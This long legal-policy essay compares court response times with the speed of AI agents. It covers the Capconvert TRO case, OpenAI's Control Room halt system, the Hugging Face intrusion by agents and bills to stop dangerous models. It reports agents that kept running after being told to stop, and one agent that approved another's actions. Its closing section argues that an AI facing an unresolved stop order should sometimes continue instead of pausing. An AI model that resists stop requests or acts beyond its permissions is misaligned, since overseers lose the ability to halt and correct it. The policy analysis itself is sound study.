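Perplexity never had to obey the injunction against its shopping agent, so nobody found out how long it would have taken to comply. In another northern California case in 2026, a TRO against AI agents did take effect. The man bound by it says he told his agent to stop, but the agent went on using the data that the order had put off limits, which a faster ruling could not have prevented.

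### Brown's instructions to his agent

Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl. It alleged that he had secretly begun building a competitor while still working there and had used its trade secrets to develop Signyl's machine learning models. Capconvert obtained a TRO shortly after it sued, according to *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The TRO barred Brown and Signyl from using Capconvert's information, or any bot or AI agent developed, trained or prompted with that information or with reference to it.

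Capconvert later asked the court to order Brown to explain why he should not be held in contempt. Its expert said that the AI assistants used to develop Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information after the TRO. Brown admitted that his agents had kept using the information but denied using it himself. He said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS", and he described what was left as a "background process remaining alive".

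A cron is a job that a computer starts automatically at set times. Disabling it prevents the next run but usually doesn't stop one that has already begun. "Stop working" is even less reliable, because it is only another message for a language model to interpret. Brown described some of the later activity as "residual self-audit artifacts", which suggests that the agent may have been checking its own earlier work. To do that, it would almost certainly have had to reopen some of the files. His commands could therefore have failed even if the agent was not resisting them.

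Brown had an interest in blaming the software, and Capconvert accused him of resisting a forensic examination of one of his devices, which the TRO required. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore commands to stop, though it is much better evidence of how a court treats someone who makes that claim about his agent.

Brown had apparently relied on instructions before. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets*, quotes a document from the court record that seems to be a prompt to an AI agent. It calls staying out of Capconvert's files "the most important rule you have" and tells the agent that it broke the rule on February 26, 2026. Another bot reportedly disputed that the agent had opened any such files. Tushnet, a law professor, expects lawyers to spend many expensive hours establishing the truth. A log of which files the agent opened would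 be better evidence than either bot's account. There would also have been much less to dispute if Brown had removed the agent's permission to open Capconvert's files.

### Why the judge held Brown responsible

On July 28, 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that Brown and Signyl had violated the TRO. The judge wrote that Brown's distinction between his own actions and his agent's "rings hollow". The TRO prohibited him from using these agents at all, so it did not matter whether he or the agent had opened the files. This fits Rule 65(d), which binds people and companies, not their software.

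Brown also argued that he was "merely a lay person". The judge replied that nothing in the record suggested Brown had asked a technical expert whether his way of complying would work. The judge added that it was "self-evidently problematic" to make a technical argument about compliance while admitting he had no technical expertise.

This seems right. If a failed command were an excuse, anyone could get around a TRO by giving an agent a vague instruction and leaving it running. Even if Brown had good intentions, they might not help him. In California's federal courts, a party that did not take all reasonable steps within its power to comply can be in civil contempt even if it did not mean to disobey.

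Expert advice takes time, but a TRO binds people as soon as they learn of it. Someone in Brown's position should probably do something crude first, such as switching off the computer or cutting the agent's access to the files, and then look for an expert. Switching off the computer also preserves evidence that deleting the agent might destroy. Brown would have lost very little by doing this. When the court granted a preliminary injunction on May 26, it noted that Signyl had no clients and asked, as Tushnet quotes it, "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?"

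A bank halfway through a migration can't just shut off its agent at any moment. Stopping the agent while it was copying an account might leave that customer with an incomplete record on the new system and none on the old one. The bank would need to know in advance where the agent can safely stop.

The published accounts of Capconvert don't give the date of the TRO or how long the agent kept running, so nobody can calculate the compliance time from them. They do show that enforcement was slow, because the TRO came before the May 26 injunction and at least 63 days passed between the TRO and the ruling that Brown had violated it. Even that ruling didn't settle the matter, since a magistrate judge normally has to leave a final finding of contempt to the district judge. Coverage up to early December reports no such finding. If an agent is still reading a company's secrets, the company can't rely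 on the threat of contempt to stop it within hours or days.

### An order to a company that can cut off access

The emergency order that Jane Doe obtained against OpenAI in April 2026 was much easier to obey. Doe said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and to send her family a coded death threat. He was in custody on four felony charges, and a criminal court had just ordered his release. Doe wanted OpenAI to keep him off ChatGPT, stop him from opening new accounts, tell her if he tried to use the service, and preserve his chat logs (Hoodline, 2026).

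Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ruled on April 13, three days after she applied. He ordered that the man's "accounts will remain suspended" until a hearing on May 6, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) is time-stamped less than three hours after the hearing's scheduled start.

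OpenAI had suspended the accounts before the judge ruled, so compliance took no time. The order mainly prevented OpenAI, for 23 days, from restoring them. Doe had reason to worry that it would. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that OpenAI had deactivated the man's account once before, after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that its staff restored it the next day.

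Central control deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI was also willing to suspend the accounts and had little to lose by it, whereas Brown was building his business with the agents he had to stop. Control still helped, because OpenAI could lock the man out without his cooperation or any action by ChatGPT. But it could only lock accounts it knew were his. If he opened a new one with a different email address, OpenAI would have to discover it first, which is why Doe asked it to check for new accounts. Reports of the order mention the suspension but not these checks.

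Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded The Volokh Conspiracy, has a different objection. He allows that an emergency order like this might be justifiable, but thinks the procedure raises serious First Amendment concerns because the man was not a party to the case and nobody at the hearing spoke for him. OpenAI did raise his free-speech rights. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, and argued that keeping someone off ChatGPT for every purpose would be far too broad.

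His objection would also apply if the bank's regulator sued only the developer to save time, because the judge would then not hear from the bank.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has since described a much faster way to stop its own research models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. The research safeguards include a central system called Control Room, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

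A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how Control Room stops a job. OpenAI's monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The software stores recent permissions for a short time, so a job can keep using an old one for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

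This method is much more reliable than Brown's, which depended on the agent responding correctly to a message he sent. Control Room cuts the agent off from the model, so the agent cannot work out what to do next. It also doesn't require the researcher to have written a stop function into the program, as the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) points out.

Control Room covers every research job that runs a model, including agents in training and testing. For jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, the software also refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. OpenAI is extending this protection to its other research. The 35-second figure does not apply to the products that customers use, which run on a separate, more centralized system. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI can already take a model on that system out of service,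 but does not say how long that takes. The bank's agent would be a commercial product, so even if OpenAI had built it, a court could not assume that it would stop in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds also doesn't include the time people need to decide. On September 20, an agent working on a search task sent a question to an outside chatbot, an incident that led OpenAI to pause its training. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. The bank's agent would move about 97 accounts in 35 seconds and 25,000 in two and a half hours.

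A court order might shorten the time a company takes to decide, because the company no longer has to judge whether the agent is dangerous enough to stop. If the company takes ten minutes to confirm the order and work out which jobs it covers, and then 35 seconds to halt the agent, the agent would move fewer than 1,800 accounts after the ruling.

Another limit is that cutting an agent off from its model prevents it from choosing another step but does not stop a program it has already started. If the bank's agent had written a script to copy and delete accounts in batches, the script could keep deleting records on the bank's computers after the developer had obeyed an order to cut the agent off. Only the bank could then stop the script. Brown may have had the same problem with his background process.

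### Writing an order that covers agents

Courts have tried different ways of describing what must stop, and some are much easier to obey quickly than others:

| Order | How it identifies what must stop | What the company or person must find out first |
|---|---|---|
| The TRO in Capconvert | By how someone developed, trained or prompted the agent | Which agents have ever used Capconvert's information |
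| The injunction in Amazon v. Perplexity | By where the agent goes | Which agents enter customers' Amazon accounts |
| The TRO in Doe v. OpenAI | By the user's accounts | Which accounts belong to the man |

The Capconvert wording closes an important loophole. If the TRO had covered only the files, Brown could have deleted them and kept an agent that had already learned from them. But to obey the order, he had to know what every agent had read, and a small company may not have kept a record of that. The Amazon order, as Jones Day describes it, also covered creating or using accounts for the agent. That restriction is easier to follow, because a company can block its agents from one website without knowing how they were trained.

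According to Faegre Drinker's summary, the Capconvert TRO barred Brown from "interacting with" the forbidden agents as well as from using them. Read literally, that might have barred him from typing "Stop working". No sensible judge would punish him for that, but an order should explicitly allow the restrained party to do whatever is necessary to shut an agent down.

Faegre Drinker advises applicants to mention AI agents explicitly in the orders they propose, and advises defendants to have qualified consultants check and document how they comply. For the bank's regulator, that might mean asking the judge to order the bank to do the following:

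1. Stop the migration agent, every copy of it and every program it has started from deleting customer records.
2. Withdraw the passwords and permissions that those programs use.
3. Keep the logs and all the old records that still exist.
4. File a sworn statement by a set hour that lists each program and says when it stopped.

The regulator can't name the programs because it sees only what happens to customers. It can describe them by what they do and make the bank identify them, but the bank can do this quickly only if it already has a list of what is running. Even OpenAI took ten days in July to find the last version of its model.

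Compliance is therefore likely to be fast when the company that receives the order is willing to obey, can stop the agent without its cooperation, already has a list of the agent's running jobs, and can tell from the order which of them to stop. The government in J.G.G. was not willing to obey when Boasberg told it to bring the planes back. A court can punish a refusal to obey afterwards, but it can't supply a missing list or off switch on a Saturday morning, so the bank would have to prepare both before it started the agent.

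## Proposals for deciding faster or in advance

The bank can list its agents and fit an off switch before a dispute begins, but it can't make a judge available at midnight, as some courts already do. Some other procedures let someone other than a judge act first, and others settle the question before the agent starts.

### A judge always on duty

The High Court in London has a duty judge for civil disputes, much as Utah has one for warrants. Outside office hours, a lawyer with an urgent application phones the Royal Courts of Justice and reaches the judge's clerk. If the matter can't wait until the next working day, the judge can hear it by phone and grant an injunction before the applicant has formally started a case. The applicant promises to file the missing papers promptly, and normally to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong.

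This shortens filing time as well as ruling time. In the bank example, the regulator traced the fault at 11 p.m. but needed six hours to prepare its papers. If its lawyer had been able to telephone a judge at midnight, get an order by 1 a.m. and have the bank stop the agent by 2 a.m., the agent would have moved 60,000 accounts instead of 140,000. These times are guesses, because there seems to be no public record, like Utah's log, of how long the English duty judge takes.

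If the bank isn't on the call, English law partly makes up for its absence. An applicant who seeks an order without notice must tell the judge about facts and arguments that hurt its own case, and the court may cancel the order if the applicant fails to do so. The judge may still miss facts that the regulator doesn't know.

In the EU's courts, too, the president of the court can grant an interim order before the other side has responded, and can later change or cancel it without being asked. These courts mostly handle disputes that involve EU institutions and member states, so a developer might go to them if the European Commission ordered it to withdraw a model.

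Using this power has still taken days or weeks. On July 20, 2017, the Commission asked the Court of Justice to stop Poland from logging in the Białowieża Forest. The court's vice-president ordered a halt on July 27, before hearing Poland, with an exception for threats to public safety. A fuller order followed on November 20, 123 days after the request. In the meantime the Commission complained that the logging had continued, and the November order warned Poland of a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. In 2018, when the Commission challenged a Polish law that forced senior judges to retire early, the first order took 17 days. Even the seven days in the forest case were seven times as long as the bank's whole migration.

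For a duty judge to handle AI disputes, developers and large operators would have to give the court a phone number answered at all hours by someone with the authority to stop an agent. The judge would also need a neutral engineer on call to explain, for example, whether the bank can stop deleting without also stopping the copying. The court would have to publish each order immediately, with its start time and current status, so that a developer could check that it was real. One judge would also need power over the whole dispute, which no judge had in Anthropic's case.

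A tired judge who hears only one side at midnight will probably grant too many orders. That would be tolerable if the duty judge could order only a short freeze on irreversible steps and a different judge heard both sides in the morning. This arrangement works less well when the freeze itself does the damage. In those cases, the judge should at least telephone the bank first.

### A private emergency decision

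A developer and an operator could agree in their contract to use an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose rulings they promise to obey. Forming a full panel of arbitrators can take weeks or months, so many arbitration centers will appoint an emergency arbitrator to handle urgent requests in the meantime.

The *Arbitration Rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre* (SIAC, 2024), in force since January 2025, set short deadlines. They also let an emergency arbitrator issue, without notice, a "protective preliminary order" to stop a party from defeating the purpose of the request. Wolters Kluwer's *SIAC Rules 2025* notes that the center's previous rules didn't allow orders without notice, whereas national courts typically do.

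Suppose the developer wants to stop the bank's agent, and the center receives its application and fee at 11 p.m. on Friday:

| Step | Deadline in the rules | Latest time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The center appoints an emergency arbitrator | 24 hours (a target) | 11 p.m. on Saturday |
| The arbitrator decides on an order without notice | 24 hours after appointment | 11 p.m. on Sunday |
| The applicant gives the bank all the papers | 12 hours after the center sends out the order | 11 a.m. on Monday |
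| The arbitrator decides on the main emergency request | 14 days after appointment | 11 p.m. on Saturday, two weeks later |

The agent finishes at 8 p.m. on Saturday, three hours before the center's deadline for choosing an arbitrator. The center can shorten any of these periods, and the arbitrator can make a preliminary order before reading written arguments, so a faster decision is possible, though nobody could rely on getting one.

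Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the center received only four applications for the order without notice in the first year. An arbitrator granted one, and the remaining three went to a hearing after the other side had been told.

The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm has a longer record. According to its *New SCC Practice Note on emergency arbitrator decisions 2023-2025*, emergency arbitrators took 5.3 days on average after receiving a case and met the five-day limit 80% of the time, up from 54% in 2019–2022. The institute monitors a dedicated email address on evenings and weekends all year. Of 11 applications, arbitrators granted two in full and three in part, denied five, and dismissed one for lack of jurisdiction. Irreparable harm was the hardest requirement to prove, as it often is in court.

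The developer and the bank could do much better by choosing an arbitrator before the migration and requiring a decision within, say, two hours. Parties to large construction projects do something similar when they appoint a dispute board at the start of the work. The arbitrator could learn in advance how the agent works, which a duty judge could not.

In return, parties under the Singapore rules must obey an emergency order immediately and waive any appeal to a court as far as the law allows. The arbitrator or the later panel can still change the order. The proceedings are also confidential by default, including the existence of the case and any order, so a customer or regulator would have no public record to check whether an arbitrator had told the agent to stop.

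More importantly, an arbitrator has power only over those who agreed to the arbitration. The regulator did not sign the contract between the bank and the developer, so an arbitrator could tell the bank to finish the migration but could not release it from the regulator's order. States sometimes consent to arbitration, usually in treaties or contracts with investors, and Stockholm received two emergency applications in investment disputes between 2023 and 2025. But a regulator would rarely agree to let a private person overrule its safety orders, and probably shouldn't. Emergency arbitration could therefore settle a conflict between the bank and the developer, but the courts would still have to resolve the harder conflict with the government.

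### Act first, go to court afterwards

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs wiretaps for intelligence purposes in the United States, normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it starts listening. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize the surveillance first if he reasonably concludes that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. He must tell a judge of the court when he gives the authorization, and the government must then apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days.

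Without an order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or when the seven days run out, whichever comes first. The government then generally can't use what it learned as evidence. It can still use information that indicates a threat of death or serious injury, if the Attorney General approves.

A company that receives a regulator's stop order usually has to go to court to have it lifted. Under the surveillance law, the government must apply to a court or its authority lapses. This difference would matter a lot to a company without lawyers on call. If the regulator could stop the bank's agent at 11 p.m. and then had to apply to a judge by 5 a.m., the regulator would still need its six hours to prepare, but the agent would have moved 30,000 accounts instead of 140,000.

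The wiretap comparison fails when the judge refuses the order. A court can limit the damage from an unlawful wiretap by excluding the recordings from trial, but it can't undo a night when the bank's customers couldn't pay each other. A power to act first is therefore safer when a pause does little harm. The deadline would also have to be far shorter than seven days, and legislators might not keep it short. Congress allowed 24 hours in the 1978 surveillance law, then extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

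A developer and an operator could write the same idea into their contract. If the developer saw a danger, it could suspend the agent immediately, but it would have to either take the dispute to their chosen arbitrator within a few hours or restore the service.

### Writing the judgment in advance

If the bank had told its agent not to delete an old record until the standing payments appeared in the new system, the regulator might not have needed to intervene. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a way to enforce such rules on every act. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would list each AI system and the person or company legally responsible for it. That person or company would write the agent's permissions into a contract that combines ordinary legal text with code. Software called a legal interlock would check each act the contract covers before it happened,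 then allow it, deny it, send it to a human, or forward it to the system responsible for deciding.

The decision therefore comes before the act, and faster than any court could make it. The paper compares this to an investor who sets buying and selling prices in advance and is fairly held responsible for the resulting trades.

The person writing the rules may leave something out. In one of the paper's examples, an agent running an online shop keeps within its spending limit and deals only with approved businesses, but misleads its customers about prices, which neither rule would catch. The contract can therefore also require a check against a broader standard, such as whether a message is misleading. A further component would learn from the human's past decisions, but it could only add restrictions to those in the contract.

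#### When the human can't keep up

Cases the rules don't settle go to the responsible person, who may get tired or start approving everything. If 1% of the bank's accounts raised a question, that person would have to make 100 decisions an hour. That leaves 36 seconds for each, about a fifth of the time a typical Utah judge spends on a warrant.

AULA has several safeguards against this. The agent can't suppress or bypass a question, and an approval covers only the specific act the person saw. Too many questions at once would automatically narrow what the agent may do or bring in a second approver. An agent can't approve a question from a copy it has created. That rule addresses part of the problem in the Hugging Face intrusion, where one agent posted a go-ahead for another, although those two may have been equals rather than parent and copy.

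The paper accepts that the system can't make anyone think carefully. The system would record who gave a careless approval but wouldn't prevent it. Automatically narrowing the agent's permissions would also partly stop the agent. In the bank's case, that could leave the migration half-finished because an employee was overwhelmed.

The person answering the questions would also work for the bank, so AULA doesn't by itself settle whether the bank or the regulator has authority. It could help that the contract can require approval from two or more separately run interlocks for certain acts, much as a bank may require two signatures on a large payment. If mass deletions needed approval from both the bank and the developer, neither could destroy the records alone. A law could require the regulator's approval too. Any of the three could then block a deletion without going to court, and whoever wanted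 to go ahead with it would have to ask a judge.

#### How a court's decision would reach the agent

A clause in each contract could identify the laws and court decisions that apply to the agent. Before the agent acted, the system would look up the current status of each one. If a court reversed a decision, the system would record the change and use it in later checks. It would also record which version of the law each check applied, so a judge could see this later.

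This could have kept an agent from stopping on March 9 because of the injunction against Perplexity, which was on hold, but only if someone had entered the hold correctly. The paper's examples of usable legal databases cover statutes and regulations in places such as Australia and the United States, and it acknowledges that most registers don't issue machine-readable notices of changes. A TRO that a judge signs on a Saturday morning would be even harder for a system to process, because it has no settled format, may bind only one company, and could change by the afternoon. Unless someone has turned the order into code, the system would have to interpret its text or ask a human.

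A ruling by a court or another binding authority could also trigger revocation, which cancels the agent's authority. The system would send the revocation to the agent's interlock and invalidate the credentials of every sub-agent below it. Once notified, other organizations would refuse to deal with the agent or its sub-agents. An organization that hadn't been notified could keep accepting an old credential until it expired, so the expiry time limits the delay. If a complete stop would cause serious loss, the contract could provide for narrower permissions instead.

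The system would record when the agent lost its authority and when it stopped. Those records would give courts a measurement of most of the compliance time, which was missing in Capconvert. But the contract can give a party time to fix a breach before revocation takes effect. If the bank had 24 hours, the agent could finish the migration first, so the contract would need to exempt court orders from that period.

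AULA's designers have not yet shown that it works. They are running supercomputer simulations to compare the harm agents do with and without it, but they have reported no results and haven't published how much delay the checks add. The paper says AULA would prevent certain failures "by construction", but it describes this as a design claim that still needs a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. It also says that AULA's effect depends largely on how many agents are registered. The July agents broke into Hugging Face through weaknesses in its systems, so a rule that companies should refuse unregistered agents might not have kept them out. Because the bank's agent deletes the bank's own records, no other organization's interlock would normally check the deletion.

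### Settling the law sooner

Rules written in advance are only as clear as the law behind them. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts have taken far too long to clarify that law. His main example is copyright. It was obvious by late 2022 that courts would have to decide whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted text, and at least 105 copyright suits have since been filed against those companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries, and the trial court was still far from a decision.

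Wilf-Townsend thinks such delays change the outcome. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026, while the parties in the Times case went from one dispute over documents to another. The more money and work depend on a practice, the harder it becomes for a judge to declare it illegal. Delay can also hold AI back, as when a hospital avoids a useful tool because nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes. He therefore doubts that anyone can tell in advance which side a slow court will help.

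He treats Anthropic's injunction in California as an exception and says the company would have suffered "a sustained wound" if the judge had refused it. The D.C. Circuit's refusal had already caused Anthropic some of that harm.

He suggests that legislators rely less on private lawsuits to establish basic rules. Agencies could write and enforce the rules instead. Laws could set clear rules for liability or list precautions that protect a company from it, and independent auditors could check whether companies comply. To speed up cases, legislators could also change court procedures, and judges could use their existing powers.

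His evidence concerns final decisions on big legal questions, which take years, so it doesn't show that courts are too slow to issue a TRO. Those decisions still affect emergencies, because a judge can rule on the bank's case much faster at 5 a.m. if an earlier case has decided whether the regulator has power over migrations. But a court or legislature that moves faster may adopt the wrong rule before anyone understands the technology, and a clear but wrong rule will cause the same mistake in every later emergency.

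### Bills to block a model

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government its own power to stop dangerous models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on July 23 that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Neither proposal has become law.

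The proposals differ most clearly on whether a judge is involved before or after the order is issued. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a model's release. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the conditions. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

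Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the department. Only then could the department prepare its case and go to a judge. That may be fast enough for a release scheduled weeks ahead, but it would be too slow for an agent already at work. The July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about 60 hours.

Neely welcomes a test that a court can enforce, but points out that much depends on what "imminent" means, who has to prove it, and who may apply to the court. He also worries about letting a company write the test it would be held to. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The high threshold would exclude the bank's agent, which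 could cause a lot of trouble without killing anyone or costing a billion dollars.

The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would instead give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" but doesn't say which court would review a stop order or how soon. If the final law set no deadline, a developer would probably have to ask for ordinary emergency relief, and Anthropic waited weeks for each of the two rulings on its requests for such relief.

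The SAFE AI Act would also leave states free to adopt stronger protections, so a developer could receive orders from both a state and the federal government. If both orders only restrict the model, the developer can comply with both by obeying the stricter one. The orders could conflict if one required the developer to keep the model running, for example because a hospital or an army depended on it.

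Congress could combine the two approaches. The government could stop a model immediately in a real emergency, but the order would lapse unless the government applied to a named court within a day and the court confirmed it within a few more days. A developer that received a mistaken order would lose days of business instead of weeks. Even a few days might be too long for an agent halfway through a task, so the law should also let the developer ask the duty judge for permission to bring the task to a safe stopping point.

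## Court time and agent time compared

Every proposal for faster decisions shortens some part of the wait, but the delays in the recorded cases occurred in different parts of it. In addition to the four intervals, the table shows appeal time, which runs from the first ruling until a higher court decides whether that ruling stands. "Unknown" means that published accounts of the case don't give the time.

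| Case | Discovery | Filing | Ruling | Appeal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah search warrants (typical) | Unknown | Unknown | 3 minutes after the judge opens the file | Rare | Unknown |
| J.G.G. v. Trump, first TRO | None; sued before the act | None | 8 h 28 min | 23 days | Hours |
| J.G.G. v. Trump, second TRO | None | None | About 8 h 30 min | 23 days | Not obeyed, as the judge read it |
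| A.A.R.P. v. Trump | Hours | Hours | 23 h 18 min | 8 h 50 min of the ruling time | Immediate |
| xAI v. Ellison | None | 83 days | 2 days (TRO), 37 days (preliminary injunction) | Pending | No order to obey |
| Doe v. OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | 3 days | None reported | None needed |
| Commission v. Poland (logging) | Unknown | Unknown | 7 days | None | Disputed |
| Anthropic, California | None | 10 days | 17 days | Pending | Obeyed after a 7-day hold |
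| Microsoft v. Does | Unknown | Unknown | At most 22 days | None reported | Unknown |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | None | 12 days | 28 days | Rehearing request pending | No order to obey |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | About 4 weeks | About 3 months | 125 days | 148 days | Order never took effect |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Unknown | 119 days after suing | None reported after 68 days | – | – |
| California v. OpenAI | 12 days | 118 days | No emergency request reported | – | – |
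| Capconvert v. Brown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | Unknown; order violated |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because most of the cases attracted attention for being unusually urgent or bitterly contested, and people who never found out what an agent had done to them don't appear at all. Courts date their own papers, but usually nobody records when a victim first noticed something wrong or when the agent stopped. The time a judge takes to rule is therefore the best-recorded interval, which makes it easy to blame judges for the whole wait.

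### What the fast cases share

In the fastest cases, a judge was ready, the question was narrow, and the applicant knew whom the order had to reach. A Utah judge on call decides only whether there is probable cause for one search. Judge Boasberg's first order only kept five people in the country for 14 days. In Doe's case, the judge only had to keep a suspended account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government.

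Microsoft is a partial exception, because it didn't know who the defendants were but did know which website to seize. Knowing who the defendant is doesn't guarantee a quick order. Amazon knew where to find Perplexity and still waited 125 days, in part because Judge Chesney had to decide whether a user's permission could override a platform's refusal.

An applicant has some control over how narrow the question is. A court might need months to decide whether the regulator has power over the bank's migration, but it could decide much sooner whether the agent may delete old records before Monday. On a Friday night, the regulator needs only the second decision.

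### Where the slow cases lost time

For some applicants, most of the delay came before they reached a judge. Minnesota enacted its ban on AI nudification on May 7, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI took 83 days to seek a temporary restraining order, and Judge Frank refused it two days later.

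Amazon got its injunction 243 days after Perplexity launched Comet, and the case was in court for only about half of that time. PPC Land notes that Comet was at first available only to subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. This may help explain why Amazon took about four weeks to notice the agent.

Disputes over which court should decide also took time. Florida spent 101 days on this before a federal judge sent the case back to state court. The state's consumer protection claims relied on a violation of federal law, but Mealey's reports that the judge did not think this gave the federal court jurisdiction. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request for an injunction as "under deliberation". Anthropic had to argue much the same dispute twice, in what the law firm Jones Walker describes as separate proceedings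 in two courts under two statutes.

A duty judge would not have shortened the time xAI spent before filing. A law naming one court in advance might have saved most of Florida's 101 days and would cost less than a duty judge.

### What an agent could do during the wait

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 averaged 163 recorded actions an hour. The next table applies that rate to three of the waits, along with the rates on the quietest and busiest full days of the intrusion:

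| Wait | Actions at the average rate | At the quietest day's rate | At the busiest day's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 h 33 min, from the J.G.G. suit to the second order | 2,900 | 800 | 5,600 |
| 2 days, for xAI's TRO ruling | 7,800 | 2,300 | 15,400 |
| 17 days, for Anthropic's California injunction | 66,500 | 19,300 | 130,500 |

Each figure assumes that the agent acts at a constant rate for the whole wait. This is least realistic for the 17-day wait, because the intrusion lasted only four and a half days. An agent would probably finish its task or get stuck long before it had taken 66,500 actions, nearly four times as many as Hugging Face recovered.

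These counts of actions also don't measure harm. Most of the July actions failed, though Fortune (2026) reports that together they gradually opened a way in. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster was roughly one step in the attack, the agents took about 58 steps an hour, and the 2,900 actions in the first row would be about 1,000 steps.

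An AI agent's failed actions can still slow a court case. Hugging Face said agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", and a regulator's lawyers would have to interpret the same evidence before anyone could swear to the facts.

The timing of one action can matter more than the total. In J.G.G., the detainees' lawyer warned the court about 45 minutes before the hearing that two flights were due to leave that afternoon, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The first took off about 80 minutes before Judge Boasberg gave his second order. If he had ruled 16 hours after the suit instead of 17 and a half, both planes would still have been on the ground. A court can work more slowly than an agent as long as it rules before an irreversible step.

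### When the wait should change the interim default

Until a court rules, the AI has to pause or continue. Once a court has issued an order that is in force, the AI should obey it, and the calculation below no longer applies. Before then, five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the stop order is valid.
- T is the number of hours until a ruling.
- c is the hourly cost of pausing if the order is invalid.
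- h is the hourly harm of continuing if the order is valid.
- L is a one-time, irreversible loss that happens early in the wait if the order is valid and the AI continues.

Pausing is a mistake only if the order is invalid, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of pausing is (1 − p)cT. Continuing is a mistake only if the order is valid, so its expected cost is p(hT + L).

If nothing irreversible can happen, L is zero, and pausing has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)cT is less than phT. T appears on both sides and cancels, so a faster court reduces the loss from a wrong choice but doesn't change which choice is better. If c and h are equal, the AI should pause whenever the order is more likely than not to be valid, whether the court takes an hour or a year.

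When continuing risks an irreversible loss, the cheaper choice can depend on how long the ruling takes. Suppose the order has a 20% chance of being valid, c and h are both $10,000, and L is $1,000,000. Pausing has an expected cost of $8,000 an hour, while continuing has an expected cost of $2,000 an hour plus $200,000 for the possible irreversible loss. Pausing therefore avoids the $200,000 but costs $6,000 more per hour, so it is cheaper only if the ruling comes within about 33 hours.

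| Wait | Expected cost of pausing | Expected cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 h 33 min | $140,000 | $235,000 |
| 2 days | $384,000 | $296,000 |
| 17 days | $3,264,000 | $1,016,000 |

With these numbers, the AI should pause if it expects a court as fast as the one in J.G.G., and continue if it expects to wait two days. A slow court therefore weakens the case for pausing, even though an agent can do more damage during a long wait. The largest loss from continuing comes early however long the court takes, while the harm from a wrongful pause keeps growing.

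The result depends heavily on p. With the other values unchanged, these are the longest waits for which pausing is cheaper:

| Chance that the order is valid | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 hours |
| 20% | 33 hours |
| 30% | 75 hours |
| 40% | 200 hours |
| 50% or more | No limit |

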